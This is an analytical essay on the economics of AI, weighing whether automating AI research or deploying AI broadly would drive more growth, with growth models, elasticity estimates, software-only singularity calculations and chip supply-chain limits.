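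Epoch AI checks the figure for private research against US spending. Capital deepening accounts for about 50 per cent of productivity growth and private research for about 10 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, which is the same ratio. We would expect the ratios to match if returns to both kinds of investment diminished equally fast. But firms set their research budgets by what they expect to earn from the research, so those budgets don't measure its benefits to others.

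### Ten times the workers or ten times the research

Output elasticities are more useful for estimating what would happen if AI made one input much more plentiful, because we can't infer that from a share of past growth. If an input has an elasticity of ε, multiplying it by ten multiplies output by 10^ε.

Epoch AI puts the elasticity of labour at about 0.6 and thinks this is probably around five times the elasticity of research, which would then be about 0.12. It also considers an elasticity of research of around 0.3, implied by the results of Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors (2020). They assumed that research causes all growth in total factor productivity.

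| Input multiplied by ten | Elasticity | Output, with capital fixed | Output, if capital grows in step with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.6 | 4.0 times | 10 times |
| Research, at one-fifth of labour's elasticity | 0.12 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Research, from Bloom and co-authors | 0.3 | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |

The third column holds everything else fixed, including machines, buildings and, in the first row, technology. It also assumes that each elasticity stays the same however much of the input is used, which is doubtful because workers get in each other's way when they have too little equipment to share. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, according to a study that Epoch AI cites. At that value, ten times the labour with the same capital would give about 3.0 times the output instead of 4.0. In the last column,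 investors respond to higher output by building more, which raises every figure, but labour's the most.

Multiplying labour by ten takes far more workers than multiplying research by ten, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, according to Epoch AI. In an economy with 2,000 ordinary workers and 100 researchers, all on the same pay, adding 20 AI workers to ordinary jobs would increase labour by 1 per cent and output by 0.6 per cent. Adding them to research instead would increase the number of researchers by 20 per cent. Even if the elasticity of output to research is only 0.12, output would eventually rise by about 2.2 per cent, provided that laboratories and equipment grow too.

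With 18,000 AI workers the result reverses. In ordinary jobs they would multiply labour by ten and output by 4.0, while in research they would multiply output by only 1.9. So Epoch AI's own figures suggest that the first AI workers could do society more good in research, and that ordinary work becomes the better use once there are a great many of them. (With an elasticity of 0.3, research would stay ahead even then, though nobody should trust a formula that far outside its data.)

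Research that is good for society may still be a poor use of an AI company's computers. Barnett argues that the company would not collect the wider benefits of research. The argument is a good one about biology research but weaker for AI research, because the company sells the models that AI research improves.

### What the one-fifth leaves out

Research benefits many people who never paid for it. A firm can copy a rival's idea or use a discovery from abroad, and the gain is hard to trace back to a laboratory in growth accounts. Epoch AI accepts that this is plausible but doubts that research explains most total factor productivity growth, because productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons. Even if research caused all of that growth, it would account for 0.8/1.9, or 42 per cent, of labour productivity growth.

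The treatment of capital deepening is a more serious problem. If firms could have bought only 1988 machines, they would soon have run out of profitable uses for them, so much of their later investment depended on someone inventing better ones. In the simplest model of long-run growth, capital grows as fast as output, and each point of total factor productivity growth eventually produces 1/(1 − α) points of labour productivity growth, where α is capital's share of income. If α is 0.4, research's contribution rises from 0.4 points to about 0.67, and its share of growth rises from a fifth to about a third. If research also gets credit for all total factor productivity growth, its share is 70 per cent.

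Official accounts may also attribute some of research's contribution to capital. US statisticians have counted research spending as investment since 2013, so part of what a firm earns from its own research can appear as capital deepening.

But if research gets credit for the investment it encourages, labour should too, because a large supply of AI workers would also make it worth building more offices, machines and power stations. The last column of the table includes this extra investment for both, and labour still has a much larger effect than research for the same proportional increase.

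Another criticism is that official statistics define research too narrowly. An engineer who rearranges a production line or a shopkeeper who tries a new way of managing stock may be inventing something, but neither is likely to appear in the research figures. Counting them would raise the share of growth attributed to research. It would also strengthen the case for broad deployment, because this kind of invention happens wherever people work, and an AI system in a data centre could do it only for firms that used it in their operations.

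Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI claim that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. This is compatible with new technology being essential to growth, because they distinguish formal research from technological progress, which also needs infrastructure, tools and the labour of people who build inventions and put them to use. They agree that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the recent American rate.

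Measures of economic output also miss much of what people want from science. A cure for cancer could be worth far more to patients than it adds to gross domestic product (GDP). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of an economics journal, suggests that better health from AI research could matter more to human well-being than faster growth. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman are thinking of benefits like these when they single out science, and growth accounting can't show that they are wrong.

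### Weak links

If AI can do ordinary work as well as research, growth might be expected to take off quickly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain why it might not. They are economists at Stanford, and they treat production as a long list of tasks that are all essential. Either people or machines can do each task, and output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ below 1, so the scarcest tasks cap output, and they call those tasks weak links.

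Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and those tasks now account for a share s of all costs. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by about 19 per cent. Making 95 per cent of all tasks infinitely productive would multiply output by only 3.6. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also found that when tasks strongly complement each other, most of the gain comes near the end of automation, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

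The results depend heavily on σ. Unlimited remote work raises GDP by 19 per cent if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, but by 50 per cent if it is 0.5, and GDP more than triples if it is 0.75. They base their value on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, treating those estimates as an upper limit for σ. They also point out that computers have become vastly more powerful, yet their share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3.0 per cent now. That is what one would expect if computers are of limited use without more of everything else.

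### Machines that improve faster than people

To apply the model to the future, Jones and Tonetti first fitted it to the past. They divided total factor productivity growth as follows:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

where the improvements are in how well machines and people do the tasks they already have. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Nearly all the growth came from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

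Better machines would have achieved little if they had been used only for the tasks they did in 1950. Those tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further hardly mattered, while people did everything else at much the same speed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that freezing the list of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated at least 87 per cent of total factor productivity growth. Automation accounts for around half of all economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave that February.

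This supports the objection that capital deepening depends on new technology, because the machines had to get better, but it doesn't show that formal research improved them. It also implies a large role for broad deployment, since the gains came from using machines for more and more tasks.

The main weakness is Jones and Tonetti's measurement of automation, which they describe as heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, so about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks were automated each year. If the true rate was half that, the lower limit on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

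### A slow explosion

In their model of the future, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger output pays for more research. Ideas also become harder to find. The equation for new ideas is

growth in the stock of ideas per year = q R^λ Q^φ

where R is the output spent on research, Q is the stock of ideas and q is a constant. Jones and Tonetti follow Bloom and co-authors, one of whom was Jones, in setting λ to 1 and φ to −2. Ten times the research then eventually gives 10^(1/3), or about 2.2 times, the ideas, which is close to what the elasticity of 0.3 implies.

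They ran two scenarios. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This scenario starts from growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual US rate.

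These figures come from the March 2026 version and have changed a good deal between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and put income 19 per cent above trend in 2060. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from May, shows income about 15 per cent above trend, apparently also in 2060, and growth of up to 13 per cent in the fast scenario. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor 2026), a blog post from July, gives σ as 0.2 and dates the 13 per cent growth to 2040. Growth in the fast scenario has therefore increased across the revisions, but the slow scenario has remained slow in all of them.

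Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, predicting that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. After that, the weak links would be things like energy instead of human labour. If that happened, the long tail of human tasks that holds back growth in the model would disappear. But the evidence for this prediction is mostly that AI has been completing longer and longer tasks on computers, which differ from physical work such as rewiring an old building.

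The equation for ideas matters more to the dispute over broad deployment than any of these forecasts. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same final output as everything else, so a single process automates both. Their model therefore can't represent an AI company that automates its own research while hospitals and builders carry on as before. They show how slowly growth might accelerate on the assumption that AI spreads through research and the rest of the economy together.

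### The most valuable use and the earliest one

Companies need not automate the largest part of the economy first. Critics of Epoch AI's essay give several reasons why companies might automate AI research early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could be profitable even while AI workers are expensive to run. Failures also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for a hundred bad ones. Few regulations require a person to do the work, and AI companies already understand the job and have years of their own records to train AI on.

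None of this contradicts the one-fifth estimate. Research could be among the first jobs that AI takes over whether it contributes a fifth of growth or a twentieth. Epoch AI bases its view that research won't be among the first on a separate argument about how many skills a researcher needs.

Governments may not choose where to use AI by economic value either. A country that fears its rivals could use AI for chips, cyberattacks and weapons before consumer goods, even if consumer goods would add more to output. Industries that make up a small share of the economy can also do a great deal of harm. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can have very serious consequences. In his example, unlimited free software would barely raise GDP, but someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial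 system.

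## Whether AI research could speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips

A much smaller model than Jones and Tonetti's can represent an AI company that automates only its own research. In the model, the company has a fixed stock of chips, and only the quality of its software and the amount of research that the software makes possible change.

### Why the doublings could get shorter

Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when the company can do twice as much with the same chips. Let R be research input, which for now is just the number of researchers, whether human or AI. A grows at a rate proportional to

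R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software at half the rate once it is twice as good.

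People do not multiply when software improves, but AI researchers do. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put numbers into this model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate AI research, and the two people who wrote the Forethought report. The paper sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

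Better software alone currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long, the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. About 17 months after full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

The model is not reliable as a literal forecast beyond that point. The remaining doublings would together take only about two more months, after which A would be infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that the formula must fail before then, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and r must eventually fall below 1. Training time would be a problem even earlier. A leading company's training run can take three months or more, so a company that wanted a year's progress every five weeks would need much shorter runs or would have to keep improving a model it had already trained.

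The 17-month estimate also depends on the individual values of λ and β. Their ratio, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but not how soon. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers ever get in each other's way. If we halve both exponents, r stays the same but the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months.

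### What the estimates of r can and cannot settle

The simplest way to estimate r is to compare two growth rates from the past. Progress is steady when extra researchers exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find, and in that case

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

If efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that this shortcut can overestimate r, and probably did by a lot for computer chess. They used statistical methods to estimate r for five kinds of software.

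| Kind of software | Returns to research effort, r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 (central estimate) |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (which finds the best plan within given limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The estimate for chess, which has the best data, is below 1, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call even that evidence weak because they could not correct for reverse causation. For example, good progress on a chess program may attract more programmers.

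Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so an r below 1 remains quite possible in two of the three fields. Epoch AI judged in its 2025 essay on the value of research that a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if researchers were the only input, which seems about right given these ranges.

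The main problem with the estimates is that AI researchers had more chips to work with every year, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research may have come from the chips. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in small runs, so researchers limited to 2015 computers would have gained much less from it. On a fixed stock of chips, r could be lower than the historical figures.

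Other errors could bias the estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in each field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. The estimates measure how much compute a company needs to train a model, but the number of AI researchers it can run depends more directly on how much compute each one needs to run. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would raise r. And an increase in researchers' ability might be worth more than the equivalent increase in their number, if the best researchers can do work that mediocre ones can't do in any number.

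### Adding experiments

Suppose now that research needs two inputs: researchers, L, and experimental compute, K. A standard way to combine them is

R = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If L and K both start at 1, so does R. We can then hold K fixed and see how much extra researchers achieve.

At an elasticity of 0.7, ρ is −0.43. With 100 times as many researchers, L^ρ is 0.14, and the average of 0.14 and 1 is 0.57. Raising 0.57 to the power of 1/ρ, which is −2.33, gives an R of 3.7. As the number of researchers grows without limit, L^ρ approaches 0 and R approaches 0.5 to the power of −2.33, or 5.0.

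| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.9, the speedup has a ceiling in theory, but a company would need an implausibly large number of researchers to get near it. At 0.5 or 0.7, a hundredfold increase in researchers achieves most of the possible speedup.

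Increases of this size are plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per task when given up to eight hours. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, whereas OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers on these figures if expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's. Given the uncertainty, the number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million.

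These AI researchers would run on chips that the company also wants for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from around early 2025, argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. It concludes that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than the best human researcher's, the company should run no copies of it and keep the chips for experiments.

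That claim is too strong. By the central estimate above, 1 per cent of OpenAI's capacity would run 200,000 AI researchers. Even if a company had to give up a tenth of its experiments to get a hundred times as many researchers, its research input would still rise to 3.4 times its previous level, given an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between researchers and experiments.

### An elasticity borrowed from factories

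Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they used 0.7, the figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They wrote that an elasticity this low would make a software-only singularity "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold.

With unlimited researchers, R jumps to 5.0 and can't rise any further. If λ and β have the values that Chan and colleagues use, progress immediately becomes 9.6 times as fast. It then slows as ideas get harder to find, and is back to its original pace by the time A has reached about 9.4 times its starting level. The burst lasts about six months and achieves what would have taken more than 14 months at today's rate.

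The arithmetic is correct, but manufacturing is a poor guide to the elasticity. A researcher who is short of chips can design a more informative experiment, run it at a smaller scale or think harder about which one to run, while a factory worker without a machine has few ways to compensate. The manufacturing figure also describes ordinary changes in the number of workers per machine, and nobody has seen a factory with a thousand times as many workers and the same machines. Substitution might well get harder at such extremes, so the true elasticity could as easily be lower than 0.7 as higher.

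As evidence, Besiroglu told Patel that ordinary software has improved by about 30 per cent a year, close to the rate at which chips improved, and that AI software began to improve faster when AI companies began to use far more chips. He also said that laboratories with many chips produce most of the new methods, and that several of the best-known methods, including the transformer, are ways to use more chips at once.

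This evidence suggests that chips matter to research, but it can't show how well researchers could substitute for them, because better software also makes chips more worth buying, which would produce the same pattern. Patel objected, as Kokotajlo had, that some companies have overtaken rivals that had more computing power. Erdil replied that one should expect this if the inputs are complementary, since a badly run laboratory can be short of good research just as a well-run one can be short of chips.

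### A third of the progress on a thirtieth of the chips

According to Patel, Kokotajlo asked human AI researchers how much their progress would slow if they had one-thirtieth of their computing power, and they said they would make about a third of their usual progress. He chose one-thirtieth because he supposed that AIs doing research would think 30 times as fast as people, so on the same chips they would have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. If the AIs made a third as much progress per hour of thought, they would still progress ten times as fast as people.

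If progress is proportional to R, the formula above implies that at an elasticity of 0.7, cutting K to one-thirtieth cuts R to about a tenth rather than a third. For R to fall only to a third, the elasticity would have to be about 1.8, which would mean there is no ceiling.

Patel then summed up the survey differently, saying that with a tenth of the compute, progress "only goes down one third", which would leave two-thirds. No elasticity can produce that result in the formula as it stands, because R would fall to 0.55 even if researchers were perfect substitutes for chips. His first wording is probably correct, because it fits the reason for choosing one-thirtieth. But Patel was describing someone else's informal survey from memory, and he didn't say how many people had answered.

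A single answer like this can't determine the elasticity anyway, because the formula's weights are also unknown. Setting both to one half is arbitrary, and they should reflect how much research initially depends on each input. If compute's weight is 0.18 instead of 0.5, an elasticity of 0.7 fits the survey exactly, and unlimited researchers would multiply R by 53.

Inference Magazine quotes another guess, from a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, that the programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. At the same elasticity of 0.7, that implies a weight of about 0.8 for compute, so unlimited researchers would raise R by a factor of only 1.7. The previous guess implies a ceiling 30 times as high, though both guesses come from people in the same line of work.

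Erdil raised a different objection to the survey, that a researcher who lost most of their chips could still read the results of everyone who kept theirs. If the whole industry had a thirtieth of its computing power, there would be much less to read, and nobody has tested that case.

Besiroglu said that some AI companies have several teams training models with different amounts of staff and computing power, though none has published a comparison. He doubted that a comparison would settle much, because the teams' resources are never very unbalanced. The formula supports his doubt. With equal weights, doubling the researchers and keeping the same chips multiplies R by 1.38 if the elasticity is 0.7 and by 1.46 if it is 2, and no company could measure research progress well enough to detect that difference. With a hundred times the researchers, R is multiplied by 3.7 at the lower elasticity and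 by 30 at the higher one.

### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

So far K has stayed fixed because the number of chips is fixed. But researchers use chips to run experiments, and as Patel pointed out, better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. A company can now repeat a training run on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for much less than it cost then.

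If he is right, the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers both rise in proportion to A. Neither input becomes scarce, so the elasticity no longer matters. Progress then accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the model without compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain why it might not work. Researchers may need to test their ideas on models about as large as the best ones the company trains, since a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The number of these near-frontier experiments is

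E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x is the benefit of being able to learn from smaller runs. If a company has equal amounts of both kinds of compute, it can run one full-size experiment. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand. Better software makes both the experiments and the frontier model more efficient, so it cancels out of the ratio. The old frontier gets cheaper to reach, but nobody needs to experiment there any more.

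On this view, only a larger x can help. Human researchers already use small training runs to predict how much better large ones will do, and automated researchers may get better at it. But to keep up with a thousandfold increase in their own numbers, automated researchers would have to learn as much from runs a millionth of the frontier size as people learn from runs a thousandth of that size.

Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion in software would require in each case:

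- If the elasticity between researchers and experiments is above 1, r must be above 1.
- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by the researchers' weight in the formula must be above 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2.
- If it is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

In the last case, an explosion could happen with a fixed number of human researchers, so we might expect to have seen one already. Whitfill and Wu find the condition fairly implausible.

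### Two answers from the same companies

To estimate the elasticity, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. If a company spends its research budget sensibly,

ln(compute per employee) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, the estimated elasticity of substitution between employees and research compute was 2.58. When an employee became twice as expensive relative to chips, companies used about six times as much research compute per employee. This suggests that researchers and chips can easily replace each other.

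They then allowed for the growing size of frontier models. If each experiment needs more chips every year, a company has to buy more compute per employee just to run the same number of experiments, so the extra chips don't show that it is substituting compute for researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

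The data are not good enough to show which of these two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but the two figures for 2024 differ so much that there is little reason to think anyone knows how the ratio changed.

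The first estimate is also less secure than it looks, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies a ceiling and 2.58 does not. With equal weights, the ceiling would be above 300, so it might make little practical difference.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other researchers, reports that the attempt to measure substitution was inconclusive. It also describes a more extreme form of the problem, in which some better algorithms only work in larger training runs. In its example, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 1 to 100 raises capability from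 100 to 10,000, but any further improvement in A is useless until the company has more chips.

They also suggest that researchers could get around it by looking for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Researchers may have found so many algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. A fixed stock of chips would give them a reason to focus on small runs instead.

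### How much each improvement would have to help

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of how researchers and chips combine. Instead they look at what a small improvement in AI does to AI research as a whole. Most of them are economists, and the lead author works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They want to know when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power, and they break the loop into three links:

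(growth of efficiency / growth of research effort) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems. For the first link, they use estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year, which gives a value of 1. For the last link, they use the historical relation between training compute and the index, which gives a value of 6.5. At that value, doubling software efficiency should add about 4.5 points to the index.

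A company that doubles its research effort would therefore eventually double its efficiency and gain 4.5 points. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which means each point must raise effort by roughly 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured the middle link directly, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI sped up programmers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

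As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Human work is also only part of what research needs. Both considerations strengthen their conclusion that the loop was too weak, since they reached it even with a generous figure. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over the period, and the latest points were probably worth more than the earlier ones. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may be the wrong number to divide by.

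The first link is a greater weakness, because the result is close enough that a plausible change in one number reverses it. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year. This estimate covers every stage of development, not only the main training run. If we use ten instead of three and keep the growth of research inputs the same, the threshold drops from 15 per cent to about 7, so 9 per cent is enough. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently, because companies now run so many AI systems for their own research, which would raise the threshold again.

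Cunningham and colleagues offer a second estimate of the middle link, which is less encouraging for a software-only singularity. From two older studies, they calculate that one point on the index is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. A sensible company should spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, so the gain to research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by AI researchers' share of the research budget. Reaching 15 per cent a point would require spending about half the research budget on running AI researchers if the higher figure is right, and even the entire budget would barely be enough if the lower one is.

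AI companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with what the companies spend on human researchers and experiments. Both of the older studies used earlier models on different tasks, so the figure of one half is very approximate, though an outsider could check it if companies published detailed enough accounts.

### Spurts and leftovers

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI systems will help more with some parts of building a model than with others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the chips, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the company can at most double its overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some improvements also have limits. For example, a program that already uses half of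 a chip's potential can never run more than twice as fast on that chip.

METR saw something like this in a test where AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but found little more after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors could keep finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each further 1 per cent improvement. The agents' result comes from a single run on one problem, and newer agents may make progress for longer.

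If AI can't do some research tasks, the people doing them can also limit research output, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, automating nine-tenths of research would raise its output at most tenfold, however many AI researchers there were. But better AI should be able to do more of the tasks, and halving the share that only people can do would double that limit.

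*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology together: each chip can do more AI research, and a smaller share of tasks needs people. It explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. If the model predicted that AI research could speed itself up, that would therefore show only that AI can replace the researchers, and a fixed stock of chips could still hold research back.

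AI progress could also accelerate in only some fields. To speed up AI research, AI systems need only the abilities used in that research, and they can practise many of these quickly because a computer can check the results, such as whether a program runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely in the near term to accelerate in software, mathematics and similar fields than in everything at once. AI companies might then have systems that program extraordinarily well while the rest of the economy changes little.

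### Epoch AI's change of emphasis

Epoch AI has described the bottlenecks quite differently in two essays. In March 2025, it called a software-only singularity unlikely by default. In July 2026, in an essay on the difficulty of futuristic technologies, it wrote that bottlenecks "don't clearly seem strong enough" to stop AI from getting much better very quickly once it has automated all AI research.

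The later remark is one sentence in an essay about something else, and it refers to empirical work in general without giving a new estimate. Erdil, who co-wrote the earlier essay, had left to start Mechanize by then, so the change may be due as much to a change of authors as to new evidence. Whitfill and Wu's results, which came out between the two essays, are a good reason to be less confident in 0.7, but they don't justify confidence in a higher figure.

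The two essays are also easier to reconcile than they look, because a feedback loop that eventually stalls can still produce large gains first. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 15 points on the capabilities index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even with the elasticity that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing, a company that fully automated its research might get most of that gain within months on the chips it already had, but it would need more chips to go much further.

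## How much of the economy AI research needs: chips, data and money

Suppose an AI company automates its research, makes fast progress with better software and then runs out of easy gains. To go further, it needs more chips. It may also need data on types of work it has never done, and it has to pay for everything from sales or investors' money. All of this involves people outside the company, and the dispute is about how many of them have to change what they do.

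An industry can supply AI companies without using AI, as when a mine sells copper to chip-makers. A long list of suppliers therefore does not show that broad deployment has to come before a research explosion. It would show this only if the suppliers could not deliver enough until they and most other industries used AI.

### From quartz to a data centre

An accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI systems, starts as quartz. Refiners turn the quartz into very pure silicon, which wafer-makers grow into a single large crystal and slice into discs 30 centimetres across. A chip factory then prints circuits on each disc in layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines direct it with extremely smooth mirrors, which the German company Carl Zeiss makes.

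TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading accelerators, and each wafer spends months in its factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory. A packaging plant mounts the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a base that connects them. Other firms build the servers, the cooling and the power supply.

*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an idea of the quantities. The industry measures large numbers of chips by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a big nuclear reactor. By figures Patel had given earlier, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC made with the most advanced of the three processes involved, 6,000 made with an older one, and 170,000 wafers of memory. Together, the wafers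 would cover about two football pitches.

More money doesn't produce more chips quickly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving writes that most factories take one to two years to build and that specialised equipment can take more than a year to arrive. Prices in 2026 point to shortages at several stages of the supply chain. Dylan Patel said makers of memory and of the boards under the chips were raising prices very quickly. Some people had bought gas turbines just to resell them to data centres. He thought anyone who could get an EUV machine for $400 million could later sell it for more than $1 billion.

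He thinks the mirrors are one of the tightest limits. He expects ASML to produce about 100 EUV machines in 2030, and said that earlier in 2026 Zeiss did not think it would need to make mirrors for that many.

The interviewer found it hard to believe that anyone would leave such a shortage unaddressed. He estimated that $6 billion buys enough factory capacity to make a gigawatt of chips a year. Over five years, the first year's chips would run for five years, the second year's for four and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. At his figure of $100 billion in revenue per gigawatt-year, that comes to $1.5 trillion. Even at half that rate, which is closer to what Dylan Patel says Anthropic earns now, the revenue would be $750 billion, or 125 times the cost of the factory. Data centres, power and research would take up a large part of that revenue, but the return would still be huge.

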